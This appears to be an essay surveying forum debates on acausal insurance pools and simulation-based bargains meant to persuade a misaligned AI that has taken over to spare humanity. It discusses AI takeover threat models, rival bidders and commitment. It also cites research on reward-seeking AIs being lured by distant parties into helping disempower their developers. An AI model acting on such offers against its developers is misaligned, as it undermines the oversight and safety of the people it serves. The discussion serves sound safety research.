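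That does not show that a species would still pay after learning it was safe. To argue that it would, Greenblatt relied on counterfactual mugging. In this thought experiment, UDT recommends handing over $100 after losing a coin toss because the same policy would have earned $10,000 if the toss had gone the other way. A competent civilization is in the same position when asked to pay for others.

Greenblatt adapted the puzzle by replacing the coin with the 20th digit of pi, which the predictor did not know when it made the offer but the player could look up. This fits the insurance pool better than a coin does, because a species can also find out how competent it is by thinking. It also makes paying harder to justify. If many-worlds is right, a quantum coin lands both ways, and someone in another branch gets the $10,000. But the 20th digit of pi is even in every branch, whether or not one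 counts the 3, so a player who loses this bet pays for the sake of a world that was never possible.

If alignment was always far too hard for humanity, then the world where humanity wins and pays its share is impossible in the same way. Greenblatt thinks a civilization should ignore this impossibility when it decides whether to pay, because updateless decision theory was meant to solve this kind of problem.

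### Better deals for competent civilizations

Soares does not think his own decision theory depends on promises made in ignorance. He uses the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if she foresees that he will pay her in town. Once the man reaches town, he is safe and could leave without paying. Soares would pay, whether or not he had promised to, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines having died in the desert.

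He expects competent civilizations to reason like this about their own past. They will look for places where their history could have gone wrong and pay to save those branches, because they prefer a reality where everyone lives and the winners are slightly poorer to one where the winners keep everything and the others die. The payers make up most of the civilization's measure and the failed branches very little, so the rescue takes only a small share of the payers' resources.

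A civilization that fails almost everywhere is a much worse partner for pooling risk, because it can hardly save its own people and can only offer to insure aliens from the few branches where it succeeds. Soares thought competent civilizations would find this a poor deal and would have better uses for their insurance budget. For example, a competent civilization might contain a small group of rogues with a slight chance of launching an AI too early. The civilization could probably work out what that AI would want and offer it a trade directly. Soares guessed that many opportunities like this would use up the whole budget before any of it went to humanity.

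This objection is strongest if resources are limited. By Matolcsi's figure, a thousandth of a universe would be enough for 100,000 Earths, so a civilization that had dealt with its own rogue AIs might have plenty left. But Soares has also argued that a civilization that knows it was competent has little reason to spend what is left on insurance against incompetence.

He also asked why the winners would pay an AI at all, when they could create a lost civilization themselves. Another commenter had similarly suggested that aligned AIs simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to be killed and bring them out to live in the real one. This would require no agreement with the misaligned AI and no prediction by it. It would satisfy someone who thinks exact copies of her children are her children. But the AI would still kill everyone in the lost branch, which is what Matolcsi wants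 to prevent.

### A contract that thinking makes void

Soares's last objection was to the requirement that participants in the pool act as if they did not know a logical fact. He argued tentatively because, as he admitted, nobody has a full theory of how to do this.

He thinks of the predictor in the pi puzzle as paying the player to decide without using the digit, even if the player knows it. The player should accept if the payment is more than the information is worth to him. A late digit of pi is worth almost nothing to him, so he can take the money as long as he trusts that the predictor did not choose the digit to cheat him.

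To join the insurance pool, a civilization would have to ignore valuable information about its own competence and judge the contract without the skill that makes it good at judging contracts. Soares compared this to an offer marked void "if you try to read the fine print or think too hard about it". He expected competent civilizations to suspect a swindle and to be partly right, because humanity would be trying to get into a lower-risk pool than it deserved. He did not claim that this argument was conclusive.

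James Faville, another commenter, questioned whether competence would be so hard to set aside. People today cannot predict aliens or rescue them, so the party to the agreement would be the aligned AI that a successful civilization builds. How its makers reason may depend on their competence, but he saw no reason why their AI's reasoning should. The AI could take into account everything physical about a civilization's history up to roughly the present day. It would leave out only some of the logical facts that determine whether such a history ends in success, which Faville thought was much like leaving out a digit of pi.

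This answers the objection that the contract requires the AI to be stupid, since the AI could study every other clause as carefully as it liked. But the AI might not want to ignore those facts. If it does what its makers want, it might well tell them that they had won and owed nothing.

### Civilizations that look equally competent today

Greenblatt replied that the pool could consist only of civilizations that look about as competent as humanity does now, so it would not need to trick anyone more competent. He understood Soares to put the chance of an AI takeover at about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance that humanity avoids one and has to pay. Humanity would therefore be joining as a possible payer as well as a possible victim.

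A species with a higher risk would have to pay more. If a species loses with probability *p*, and an AI needs a fraction *c* of a universe to spare it, the species covers its own expected claims by paying

*f* = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

whenever it wins. At a risk of 35%, Greenblatt's own estimate, the payment is about half of *c*. At 85% it is nearly six times *c*, and at 90% nine times. By Matolcsi's figure for delay, the ten-millionth that he expects people to contribute would just cover the last of these.

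These premiums are enough only on average. If failures are correlated, the winners face far more claims in a bad world than in a good one. Greenblatt expected Soares to think that failures were highly correlated, but Greenblatt still thought it very unlikely that AIs would take over more than 99.9% of these civilizations. He argued that even in the worst tenth of the worlds where humanity fails, more than one in a thousand civilizations would survive. If each survivor gave a thousandth of its universe, the AIs would get about 100 times Matolcsi's figure for their loss from a year's delay. If each gave only a millionth, the AIs would get a tenth of that loss, which is still about 60 times the loss from a month's delay without aliens.

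The survival rate in the worst worlds therefore matters more than the average. Greenblatt guessed that about 30% of similar civilizations would avoid takeover even in the worst tenth of worlds, but said he had not considered this very carefully. Soares guesses that if humanity dies, fewer than one in a billion of its own branches survive. If the figure for the whole pool is that low, adding aliens who fail for the same reason does not help.

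Elsewhere in the thread, Greenblatt suggested that even if every species like humanity fails, more competent aliens might still rescue some of them. He called this even less good to depend on, and the commenter he was answering disagreed. Soares's question of why those aliens would pay also applies here.

Soares restated the proposal in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He supposed that one civilization in a thousand wins, that each winner pays a millionth of its resources, and that the AI demands a thousand times what it spends, to cover the distance, the transaction costs and any rival offers. Humanity would then get a trillionth of the AI's universe.

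On Ord's figures, a trillionth of the reachable universe contains about a billion stars, far more than people need to live on. Yet it would compensate the AI for less than two days' delay if there were no aliens, and for less than an hour's, by Matolcsi's figure, if aliens were nearby. Whether that is enough depends on how much sparing people slows the AI down.

Soares still worried that failures would be too closely correlated, that other parties might offer the AI more, and that aliens might buy the wrong thing. The aliens might, for example, pay the AI to give each human freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive. Species that join the pool to stay alive would have good reason to pay for plain survival instead, but they would have to know what counts as survival for a human.

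### Partners who may not exist

An alien civilization deciding whether to include humanity in the pool might ask whether humanity wins in any branch. If there are no such branches, humanity can never pay. Faville took Soares to be imagining roughly an 85% chance of this. If the pool's members accept only partners who actually exist somewhere, humanity may not qualify.

Faville thought a cautious buyer of insurance would prefer partners that are certain to exist. Such a buyer wants to be sure of a tolerable outcome, so a partner that probably doesn't exist is of little use, however good its terms. An agent that simply wants more resources would have no such preference. It would discount humanity's offer for the chance that humanity never wins, then accept if the offer was still good enough. With a 15% chance of success, humanity would have to promise about seven times as much as a partner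 certain to exist. Faville expected humanity's offer to be good enough in many cases, because people who care mainly about staying alive would offer very generous terms.

If he is right, the important number is the chance of success as estimated before anyone knows how hard alignment is, even if humanity's surviving branches turn out to have a measure as small as 2⁻⁷⁵. But this holds only if the partner doesn't use what it later learns. Faville listed other ways the trade could fail. Finding an AI like humanity's might take too many resources, a better opportunity might use up the partner's budget, or humanity might put too many restrictions on how the partner could use its payment. He was also unsure how many AIs from Earth would follow UDT.

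He guessed that if humanity lost control and nothing requiring fewer resources saved it, there was a 30% chance that some form of insurance trade would largely do so. He gave another 15% to evidential cooperation, in which agents help one another because each sees its own choice as evidence of the others', and 10% to similar schemes that differ more substantially.

### Rescue by contract and rescue by kindness

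A civilization might also pay to save humanity out of kindness, which Soares thought a more likely motive than insurance. He imagined a coalition of kind civilizations, perhaps including humanity's surviving relatives, buying humanity some sort of continued existence. He hoped that humans would do the same for others if they reached the stars, out of kindness as well as reciprocity.

An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to care why someone is paying it. Suppose it would spare people in exchange for one part in 100 million of a universe, and kind civilizations offer 60% of that. Another 60% from insurance would then save everyone, although neither payment would be enough alone. The insurance adds nothing if kind civilizations already offer the whole amount.

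By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save humanity. He still thought insurance was reasonably likely to matter if kind civilizations had not already paid for most of what could be bought. As a wild guess, he gave it a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risk and 20% on Soares's.

Humanity's policy on paying can affect its chance of being saved by an insurance pool, because the pool's members pay only for those who would have paid in return. A humanity that would pay after solving alignment may have some cover in the branches where it fails, but one that would keep everything has none. A kind civilization pays for people whether or not they would have paid for anyone else, so humanity's policy doesn't change its chance of being saved by one.

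Even so, Greenblatt said that people do not need to work out the details of these insurance schemes now, because what matters is whether humanity makes good choices in the worlds where it avoids an AI takeover. Faville also thought that working out the schemes was neither very important nor urgent, but that understanding the broader forces that determine when they work might be both.

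## Whether other bidders can outbid humanity

An AI that would spare people for a payment from another branch might also take payments from anyone else who can predict what it will do. Kind civilizations could add to humanity's offer, but other parties might outbid it by offering the AI more to use the same resources in a way that leaves no room for people. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gave this as one of his main reasons for doubting the plan.

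The objection that other bidders could outbid humanity depends on several premises. The AI must be willing to accept offers from parties it has never met, and parties other than surviving humans must make such offers. Some of these parties must control more measure than the survivors, or care more about what they want than the survivors care about saving Earth. Finally, the AI must be unable to satisfy both them and humanity. If all of this is true, the AI serves the higher bidder and people die. The last premise is the easiest to overlook, but without it the AI has no reason to turn down humanity's offer.

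### Who else might bid

Matolcsi lists a related way his plan could fail. An AI might think of so many possible simulators, with such different aims, that it stops trying to please any of them. Or it might obey whichever simulators seem most likely, and they might not care about humans. He considers this improbable because he doubts that many other simulators are as plausible as a successful humanity.

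Soares replied that simulators would probably make only a minority of the rival offers, because any agent that can predict the AI can try to trade with it without simulating anything. He imagined a staple maximizer in another lost branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer turns its own last planet into staples. The staple maximizer's branch might also have more measure than the branch of the humans who want to save Earth, so each planet there would count for more.

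A commenter asked why a victorious paperclip maximizer would not copy Matolcsi's plan and reward simulated young AIs for rewriting themselves to want paperclips. A young AI that expected many such offers might adopt whichever goal satisfied the most bidders. Soares added that the competition would be much fiercer if AIs also took offers from civilizations that don't exist in any branch.

Rival offers could also reach an AI before it takes over. In its 2026 post on reward-seekers, Redwood Research considers three parties who might try to influence the same AI from a distance. A competing nation could claim that it will later reward or simulate the AI depending on whether the AI helped disempower its developers. A misaligned AI that had taken over could reward those that helped it, and the developers could make promises of their own. The AI can't please all three, because it either helps overthrow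 its developers or doesn't. Redwood Research finds it worryingly likely that reward-seekers would respond to such offers, and considers the available countermeasures somewhat unreliable.

Other bidders might not be hostile, however. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that, under several decision theories, even a misaligned superintelligence could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity if it thinks it may have to deal with aliens, their AIs or simulators. Whether having more bidders helps or harms people on Earth therefore depends on what the bidders want.

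### A small auction

Nobody in the thread worked through such a competition, but an auction with invented numbers shows when a rival would matter. Suppose an AI with linear returns values its own use of Earth at 1, weighted by measure. Humanity offers it 10 to spare people, so it gains 9 by accepting. Now suppose a rival offers either 3 or 20.

| Rival's offer | What the rival wants | What the AI does | AI's total gain |
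|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Earth | Spares people | 9 |
| 20 | Earth | Gives Earth to the rival | 19 |
| 3 | A different planet of equal value | Accepts both offers | 11 |
| 20 | A different planet of equal value | Accepts both offers | 28 |

People die only if the rival offers 20 for Earth itself. If the rival wants some other planet, the AI accepts both offers, however large the rival's is. An AI with linear returns gains from every profitable trade, however many it has already made, so a rival can hurt humanity only by raising the price of something humanity also needs.

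By Matolcsi's estimates, if the AI's loss from a year's delay counts as 1, an offer of 10 is the ten-millionth of humanity's resources that he expects people to contribute. At equal measure, if everyone had an equal share of the universe, 800 people could fund that offer with their whole shares, and slightly more than 1,600 could beat the rival's offer of 20.

The bidders can't hear each other's offers and raise their own, as those 1,600 people could in a real auction, so the survivors have to predict what others will offer and set their payment high enough in advance. When Soares restated the idea of an insurance pool, he supposed that an AI might demand a thousand times what it gave up, partly to allow for rival offers. At equal measure, a ten-millionth of humanity's universe would be six times that demand if the AI lost only a month and there were no aliens nearby. By Matolcsi's figure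 for a year's delay, the same payment would be a hundred times too small.

Soares also noted that the result depends on how quickly the AI's goals become satisfied. Suppose it mainly wants to protect its own reward signal, and other buyers have already given it all the resources it can use for that. Humanity's ten planets and Earth itself would then both be worth almost nothing to it. It might therefore still spare people for the payment, but a slight risk or inconvenience would be enough to change its mind.

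Even an AI with linear returns can't grant every request. In a later discussion, Matolcsi asked how an AI would know that its simulators wanted it to protect humans rather than octopuses, or rocks, which might matter to a civilization of crystal people. The other writer answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, because it would have about 10²² stars and most agents need very little room. Matolcsi agreed that there was enough room for humans and mosquitoes. But if "agent" could mean almost anything, or if the AI also had to create agents that didn't yet exist, there wouldn't be enough room for everyone.

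### Bidders who want matter

Some rivals would be happy with any planet. A commenter compared matter and energy to Thneeds, which everybody needs in a Dr. Seuss story. Whoever gives away a Thneed loses as much as the recipient gains, and the handover takes some effort. On this view, the same would be true if an AI left people the solar system.

The commenter contrasted this with an AI that tortures simulated humans to get information. That AI might be able to change the simulations so that nobody suffered and still learn nearly as much. Humans could pay it a planet to make that change, and both sides would be much better off.

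The comparison with Thneeds is a better argument against the rival bidders than against humanity. Humans can gain by giving up ten planets for Earth, because they want Earth far more than most AIs do. Two AIs that value every planet equally can't both gain by exchanging planets. If a staple maximizer of this kind gives up two planets to get one planet's worth of staples elsewhere, it ends up with fewer staples.

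This holds even if the staple maximizer's branch has more measure. Suppose it has ten times the measure of the paperclip maximizer's branch. Two of the staple maximizer's planets are then worth 20 to the paperclip maximizer, which beats humanity's offer of 10. But those planets are also worth 20 to the staple maximizer, and it would get something worth only 1 in return, so it has no reason to make the offer.

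Soares's example works if the staple maximizer has diminishing returns in each branch. After filling its own branch with staples, it might still badly want a few in branches that have none. Matolcsi accepts that AIs with preferences like these could bargain for planets. He expects them to be rare, because unlike humans they have nothing in this universe that they already want to protect. They could also take other planets, since the AI they bargain with can reach so many that even a bidder who wants a million doesn't need Earth.

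Earth would be in danger if buyers wanted nearly everything the AI owned. If they would pay 3 for every planet it could supply, it could also get 3 for Earth, and humanity would have to offer more. Humanity would also have to outbid them for any delay, because an AI that started late would have less to sell. At a price of 20 per planet, humanity's offer of 10 would fail. But to pay 20 for every planet in a universe, the buyers would have to give up 20 universes of the same measure. Planets are scarce in this way in Soares's example, because each AI is trading the last ones it has.

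AIs with linear returns can still find ways to cooperate. Matolcsi mentions objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews. Suppose these take 20% more metal than either object alone. Two AIs with a planet each could then make about 1.67 planets' worth of each object, instead of one. Every planet, including Earth, becomes more valuable to the AI. But the survivors could make the same objects on the ten planets they offer, so their payment becomes more valuable in the same proportion.

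### An older and larger coalition

Another worry was that humanity's competitors might have had a head start of millions of years. A commenter gave the example of the Pseudosuchians, the group of reptiles that includes crocodiles. The commenter supposed that at the start of the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago, they had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilization that aligned its AI. Perhaps humans evolved in 5% of the branches since then, and aligned their AI in only 0.01% of all branches. The Pseudosuchians' descendants would then control 2,000 times as much measure as humanity's survivors.

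The commenter thought an AI would realise this and, before investigating whether it was in a simulation, commit to finding out what the dominant coalition wanted. Human wishes are easier to predict because the AI has humans to study. But the commenter found it suspiciously convenient to stop the argument at humans. The AI should probably do a little more work if that would give it access to far more powerful trading partners.

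Even if these invented numbers were right, the survivors could still make their offer. If AIs took over all the other human branches, there would be about 499 lost branches for every surviving one. By Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay, each surviving branch would have to give up about one part in 200,000 of its universe. That is 50 times what he expects people to contribute, but still a small fraction of what they own. The crocodiles' descendants would threaten the trade only if they wanted the same planet for something else, or wanted so much matter that Earth became too valuable to leave alone.

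Matolcsi gave a reason to doubt that they would care about Earth as it is now. In another exchange, a commenter had argued that people who expect an AI to respect the wishes of their descendants should avoid offending a "Corvid-god", the AI that crows' descendants might have built in another branch. By the same argument, people who think they can already bargain with simulators should stop being cruel to crows at once. Matolcsi agreed that this was a small extra reason to treat animals well.

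But he thought the two cases were different. He didn't expect many future humans to simulate worlds where crows build an industrial civilization while primates never get beyond baboons, and reward the crows for being kind to the baboons. People today don't care much more about baboons than about hippos, and he expected the crows' descendants to have as little interest in ordinary crows. Humanity's survivors would be different because some of them would have been alive in 2024, afraid that an AI would kill their families, whereas no crow of 50 million years ago wanted its descendants to protect other crows from primates.

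This makes the older coalition less likely to bid for Earth, though it might still want something that nobody has thought of. For this reason, Matolcsi later suggested that trades should begin between closely related branches. The winners in branches that split off when the AI race began, perhaps on the day ChatGPT came out, could first make a deal with one another. Together they could then deal with the winners in branches that split off earlier, and eventually with much stranger partners. He expects each step to be harder, because the AI would have to guess the values of increasingly alien minds. An AI that traded in this order would agree to spare people before it considered what the crocodiles' descendants wanted.

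### Buyers of human minds

Soares thought the most important buyers would be aliens that a misaligned AI met as it expanded through its own universe. In what he called "sale to local aliens", the AI could scan people's brains before killing them, store the scans and sell them to these aliens. The aliens would not need to hide or simulate anything. They could offer any misaligned AI they met a star for a copy of its makers. If the AI could foresee such offers, it would have a reason to keep copies.

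He thought Matolcsi's plan amounted to the same transaction. Suppose simulators secretly watch an AI give its makers one star, then reward the AI with two. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers another. In both cases, the AI gains one star and its makers end up with one.

The sale might not happen until long after the takeover. Even if the nearest aliens are as close as Matolcsi thinks possible, they and the AI would take about 50 million years to meet. A patient AI might not mind the wait, but it would have no buyer nearby when deciding whether to kill everyone.

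The buyers would also have many motives. Some might want to give people a pleasant life, while others might reshape people to suit alien tastes. Soares noticed that people who say they would rescue aliens from other AIs rarely add that the aliens must have been willing to do the same for them. He took this as evidence that such rescues come from kindness rather than agreement, which leaves people dependent on what their buyers happen to like. He told readers to expect oblivion after a takeover, or something very strange if they insisted on expecting anything.

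After his discussion with Matolcsi, Soares accepted that a meaningful share of buyers might be fulfilling an agreement. Matolcsi still wanted survivors to run their own simulations as well as buy aliens' freedom. An AI that eventually found no friendly aliens within its reach would still have a reason to spare people if it knew that civilizations commonly ran convincing simulations.

Greenblatt doubted that many aliens would pay a huge share of their resources to perform rituals on a lost civilization. He also pointed out that software can be copied for free, so the AI could sell the same mind to more than one buyer. Someone who wanted to give people a decent life could buy a copy even if someone else had paid far more to use one in a ritual. Saving people in the first place takes most of the resources. Greenblatt guessed that running the copies in a reasonable way would then take far less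 than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe.

Because the AI can sell copies of people to more than one buyer, a kind buyer can save people without outbidding the others, but this doesn't protect the copies sold to other buyers. Greenblatt noted that people might object to anyone using their uploads in strange rituals. To prevent that, a kind buyer would have to pay the AI to sell to nobody else, which would mean competing with every other buyer.

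If the AI can scan people without harming them, it could sell the scans to the aliens, leave the original people on Earth, and collect payment from both the aliens and humanity's survivors. But it could also scan everyone and then destroy the Earth, and aliens who pay the same amount either way give it no reason to spare people. The survivors therefore have to cover the extra cost of sparing people after scanning them. That cost should be no more than the whole payment needed to stop an AI from killing people, which Greenblatt estimated in the thread at roughly a billionth to a ten-millionth of a universe.

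### Bidders who want people gone

The objection is much harder to answer if a rival bidder will pay only when the AI does not spare people, because the AI then can't satisfy both that bidder and humanity, however many resources it has. Such a rival might hate humans, want Earth for a purpose that requires killing them, or insist on owning the only copies of their minds.

A forum writer who debated a similar plan with Matolcsi thought that evolution tends to produce similar creatures in different places, so there are unlikely to be any whose wish for humans to suffer is stronger than humans' wish to avoid it. Matolcsi replied that beings in the remotest possible worlds might not have come from evolution at all. AIs in ordinary branches don't either, and their training may give them strong preferences about humans.

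Humanity's bid could fail even without other bidders if the AI that took over cared deeply about doing something with Earth in particular. In the auction, the AI values Earth at 1 and humanity bids 10, but an AI with such preferences might value Earth at 20 and so refuse the bid. Matolcsi expects AIs like this to be relatively rare.

A hostile bidder would still have to outbid humans. Most reasons for acquiring matter don't justify paying 20 planets for one, whereas humans would be paying to save billions of lives. Spite could also justify that price, and a spiteful bidder with diminishing returns on resources and a branch with a lot of measure could make a very large offer. Nobody in the thread estimated how much measure such bidders control. Soares's argument did not require many of them, because he already expected the survivors to have little to spend.

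### AIs that anyone can exploit

Some AIs might accept far too little for what they give up. In the more ambitious version of Matolcsi's offer, an AI that wanted only to survive would hand over almost an entire universe in exchange for a guarantee that it would keep running, even though running one AI takes almost no resources.

Greenblatt argued in the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that competition would eliminate such a favorable deal. If one simulator could get a galaxy from an unaligned AI by using only a server's worth of resources, others would want the galaxy too. They could offer the AI better terms, or run more simulations to make it think it was more likely to be in one of theirs. Each bidder would gain by committing more resources than the previous one, until winning the galaxy took about a galaxy's worth.

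Competing bids need not defeat the modest version of the offer, which asks the AI only to spare people. The winning simulators would end up with the AI's resources, and Greenblatt thought humanity could trade with those civilizations instead. If they valued Earth at about one planet, the survivors could still offer them ten planets for it. He advised looking for trades that benefit both sides and treating attempts to exploit confused AIs as a distraction.

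In a separate forum exchange, one writer worried that misaligned AIs would compete with aligned ones to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere. Another doubted that anyone would extort more than 5% of usable resources this way, with resources weighted by how much people care about them. The second writer guessed that ordinary gains from trade would be larger, perhaps 10% of the value of this universe.

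A harsher objection is that an AI persuaded by Matolcsi's argument would never take over. One commenter thought such an AI would also fall for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward that he will almost certainly never deliver, so others would learn to exploit it and it would be destroyed. Another commenter answered that the plan doesn't rely on mugging, because an AI that accepts can expect to gain resources.

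A critic compared the offer to a bet on a coin that the other person has already looked at, because the simulators know whether the AI is in a simulation and the AI doesn't. But someone who has seen the coin can choose to offer the bet only when he will win, while the simulators have to pay every simulated AI that meets their terms. So the AI can profit from the policy as a whole despite knowing less, if it expects them to pay.

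Another commenter warned that anyone who fooled young superintelligences should expect older ones to retaliate. Matolcsi denied that he wanted to fool any AI, but admitted that persuading a survival-seeking AI to give humans everything came closest to doing so.

### The first offer to bind the AI

The order in which an AI considers offers can matter as much as their size. Once the AI has rewritten its code as Matolcsi's terms require, a rival's offer of 20 for Earth comes too late. But if the AI had already bound itself in the same way to give Earth to a rival for only 3, humanity's offer of 10 would be useless.

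Matolcsi expects a young AI to think of human simulators first, and another forum writer gave a further reason why humans might come first with an AI that follows CDT. Distant agents gain nothing by paying an AI that can't yet tell whether they have paid, and a CDT AI would not seek acausal trades, so humans might at first be the only ones who had promised it anything. The writer hoped to persuade the AI to adopt UDT and trade on humanity's behalf, while reserving a fixed share of the universe for paperclips.

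A more careful AI might prefer to wait for better offers. In the auction, it gains 9 if it commits to sparing people. If it refuses, it loses humanity's payment and gains 19 only if someone later offers 20 for Earth. So it should commit unless it thinks the chance of such an offer is above 9/19, or about 47%. An AI that expected many rich and hostile bidders might reasonably refuse, but the mere possibility of one would not justify refusing.

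A commenter suggested that an AI might keep people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own, then kill them if the trade turned out to be worthless. It would have lost little sunlight by then. Another commenter replied that most of the expected loss comes earlier, while the AI is still becoming very intelligent. An AI that waited would therefore have already made most of the sacrifice, and even a small further reward could persuade it to let people live. But it would not get the full reward under Matolcsi's terms, because that requires a binding commitment and this AI has kept the option of killing everyone.

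## Whether the survivors would pay, and whether they should

The people who most want someone to pay for Earth are those who may be about to die, but only people who are already safe will be able to pay. In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi expects his own willingness to pay to weaken once he is safe. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a small part of the universe to prevent that seems obviously worthwhile. But if humanity succeeds, he and his friends will have survived, a million years may have passed, and giving up ten planets for one may no longer seem worthwhile.

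An AI in a lost branch therefore has to guess whether the survivors will pay. An AI with linear returns that puts the chance at *q* will accept only if the exchange rate times *q* is above 1. At Greenblatt's rate of 100, any chance above 1% is enough, but at a rate of 2 it has to be above 50%. One commenter thought a young AI would have no idea either way, so it would put the chance at 50% and accept. That figure seems arbitrary, because an AI that has read most of what people have written knows a lot about how they treat old promises.

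### Promises to a later self

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the argument once the danger had passed, and to go ahead with the scheme if it still seemed good. He said that acausal trade could turn out to be really scary and that it would be unwise to make stronger commitments than necessary.

Matolcsi agreed that blackmail was a danger, but he didn't trust his later self to think carefully with nothing at stake. His later self might decide he had been a total utilitarian all along. Matolcsi asked whether he could instead promise to pay as long as no serious new drawback appeared and the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they did in 2024.

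Another commenter thought the wording made no difference, because nothing people do today can bind them after such a change. He imagined a child yelling at his future self that, if he is ever rich, he must spend all his money on comic books and action figures. The adult would ignore this. Someone else had known a few adults who made promises like this to themselves, but agreed that they were unusual.

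Matolcsi conceded that he couldn't bind himself, but he thought the comparison helped his case. The child asks for everything, while Matolcsi asks for about one part in a hundred million. For an adult with a billion dollars, that share would be $10 spent on action figures, and he would probably spend it if he had solemnly promised to as a child.

One reply was that $10 means little to a billionaire because he has already bought most of what he wants. Utilitarians of the far future might never reach that point, since they could turn every extra resource into something they value. On Ord's figures, one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe is about 200 galaxies. Another objection in the same reply was that future people might not feel they owed their former selves anything.

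This is a good reason to doubt the promise if the survivors have become utilitarians with linear returns. If they still have ordinary attachments to the people in lost branches, they may want to pay even without a promise. The promise matters most for survivors in between, who are still somewhat moved by their old fears and could decide either way.

Greenblatt thinks promising in advance is useful only in the fairly narrow case of someone who follows evidential decision theory and cares less about other branches than about her own. Someone who cares about other branches as much as her own can wait, because she will still want to save them later. Someone who follows updateless decision theory will pay whether or not she has promised to. Someone who follows causal decision theory doesn't care whether her promise is evidence that people elsewhere are making similar ones.

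He saw more value in clarifying how humanity was likely to pay, so that AIs could predict it more easily. He also acknowledged that a well-specified binding commitment might help with an AI that can't yet predict distant survivors. But humanity's commitment alone wouldn't save the people who made it, because the payment for them has to come from other branches or from aliens.

Matolcsi ended with a weaker promise than he had first wanted to make. He promised that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was. He will then argue for the scheme, and spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it if necessary, provided that nobody has found a new reason against it and it would only mean leaving a small part of the universe unused. He invited others who feared death from AI, and who weren't strict utilitarians about the long-term future,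 to leave similar promises in the comments, hoping these would show future AIs that people were serious.

Even survivors who want to save the lost Earths may leave the payment to others, since each of them gets what she wants no matter who pays. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to escape. It considers evidential cooperation as one remedy. If someone moves a dollar from a private goal to one she shares with many agents who reason as she does, her choice is evidence that they will do the same, so the shared goal may gain far more than a dollar.

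If all 8 billion people in Matolcsi's divided universe contributed equally to cover a year's delay, each would lose only a hundred-millionth of a share. A tax could easily collect this, but it would also take money from people who think the payment is wrong.

### Caring only about the actual world

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the survivors should pay if paying was the best policy before they knew the outcome, even though they are now safe. The same reasoning applies in counterfactual mugging.

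The commenter with the comic-book example had been known as a supporter of UDT. Another commenter asked why he expected his later self to follow it when he didn't expect that self to keep promises. He answered that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, though he still preferred it to any other specific theory. If his later self followed it, he said, it would be because it seemed right to him at the time. He was even more opposed to building UDT into AIs, because they might never find a reason to abandon it.

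The person who had questioned him rejected UDT for a different reason. He cared only about the real world, and he thought it would be a mistake to act as if he also cared about worlds that don't exist. People usually defend acting this way by arguing that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time, but he saw no independent reason to accept this requirement.

The first commenter found this position puzzling. If someone cares only about the real world, it is odd for her to bind her later self, who will know more about which world is real. The other replied that the two selves have different incentives. Parfit's hitchhiker benefits if the driver predicts that he will pay, but once he reaches town he is better off keeping his money.

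Someone who cares only about what is real has no reason to pay if there is only one world. If many-worlds is right and she wants to save the people in the lost branches, she still has to believe that her decision to pay is linked to what the AI does in a branch she can't affect. Causal decision theory gives her no reason to believe this.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi accepts that giving ten planets for one is a loss to a total utilitarian. He describes his own moral views as a parliament in which the utilitarian faction isn't interested in the deal, while the common-sense factions want it for the sake of his friends and their children. He had become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the previous year, but said the common-sense factions still held far more than one in a hundred million of the seats.

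If each faction controls a share of Matolcsi's resources equal to its share of the seats, the common-sense faction can easily pay for a year's delay by itself. He thinks the same is true of humanity as a whole. Soares suggested that the survivors would find better uses for their resources, and Matolcsi replied that those who want to pay can do so from what they own, without involving the utilitarians. Nobody would pay if everyone eventually became a total utilitarian, or if the majority prevented the rest from acting on their values, but Matolcsi said such a future didn't sound very glorious to him.

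This makes it more likely that someone will pay, but a utilitarian would still think it a mistake to spend galaxies that could have held vast numbers of happy people.

One commenter argued that the wish to save each Earth doesn't fit any consistent set of values. Someone who wants human society to continue somewhere already has that in every surviving branch, so she doesn't need to pay for more. Someone who values each additional human society equally should create as many as she can, and has no reason to ask each AI for exactly one Earth or to stop after a billion years. The commenter suspected that people have a deep intuition that there is only one of them, even while making plans that involve many copies.

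Matolcsi thought this was probably right. But he expected every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent, citing the problems that infinite numbers of people cause for ethics. He still thought it was worth giving up a few planets to satisfy such a strong intuition.

Someone can avoid part of the dilemma by caring about people unequally. A parent who wants her own children to live doesn't have to value every possible child, and she may want them to live in each branch where they exist. But her reason is then an attachment to particular people, which has to last the million years that Matolcsi worries about.

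### Recreating the dead

The survivors could also spend their resources making new copies of the people who died. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not sure he would rather save humanity in other branches than simulate it in his own. He could also physically rebuild Earth as a reserve, like the theme park in *Westworld*. He thought this would be a lot easier than trading with an AI.

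Rebuilding Earth would also take far fewer resources. It needs one planet, while Greenblatt's payment of a millionth of the universe is about 20,000 galaxies on Ord's figures. Another commenter suggested that the survivors should at most pay the AI to kill everyone instantly and painlessly, after which the survivors could simulate the same people themselves.

If a copy of a person is as good as the original, the survivors might not need to make copies. When two branches split recently, most of the people who die in one are still alive in the other, with nearly all the same memories. So the payment makes sense only to someone who cares about the particular people an AI would kill.

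Habryka thought that mixing simulations into such questions could lead to absurd results. He could promise to simulate many early Earths where humanity survives, then announce that humanity will not go extinct. He could also simulate many worlds where AI advances slowly to win an argument about whether it will advance quickly. But he granted that wanting to stay alive in the real universe is more reasonable than wanting to win an argument.

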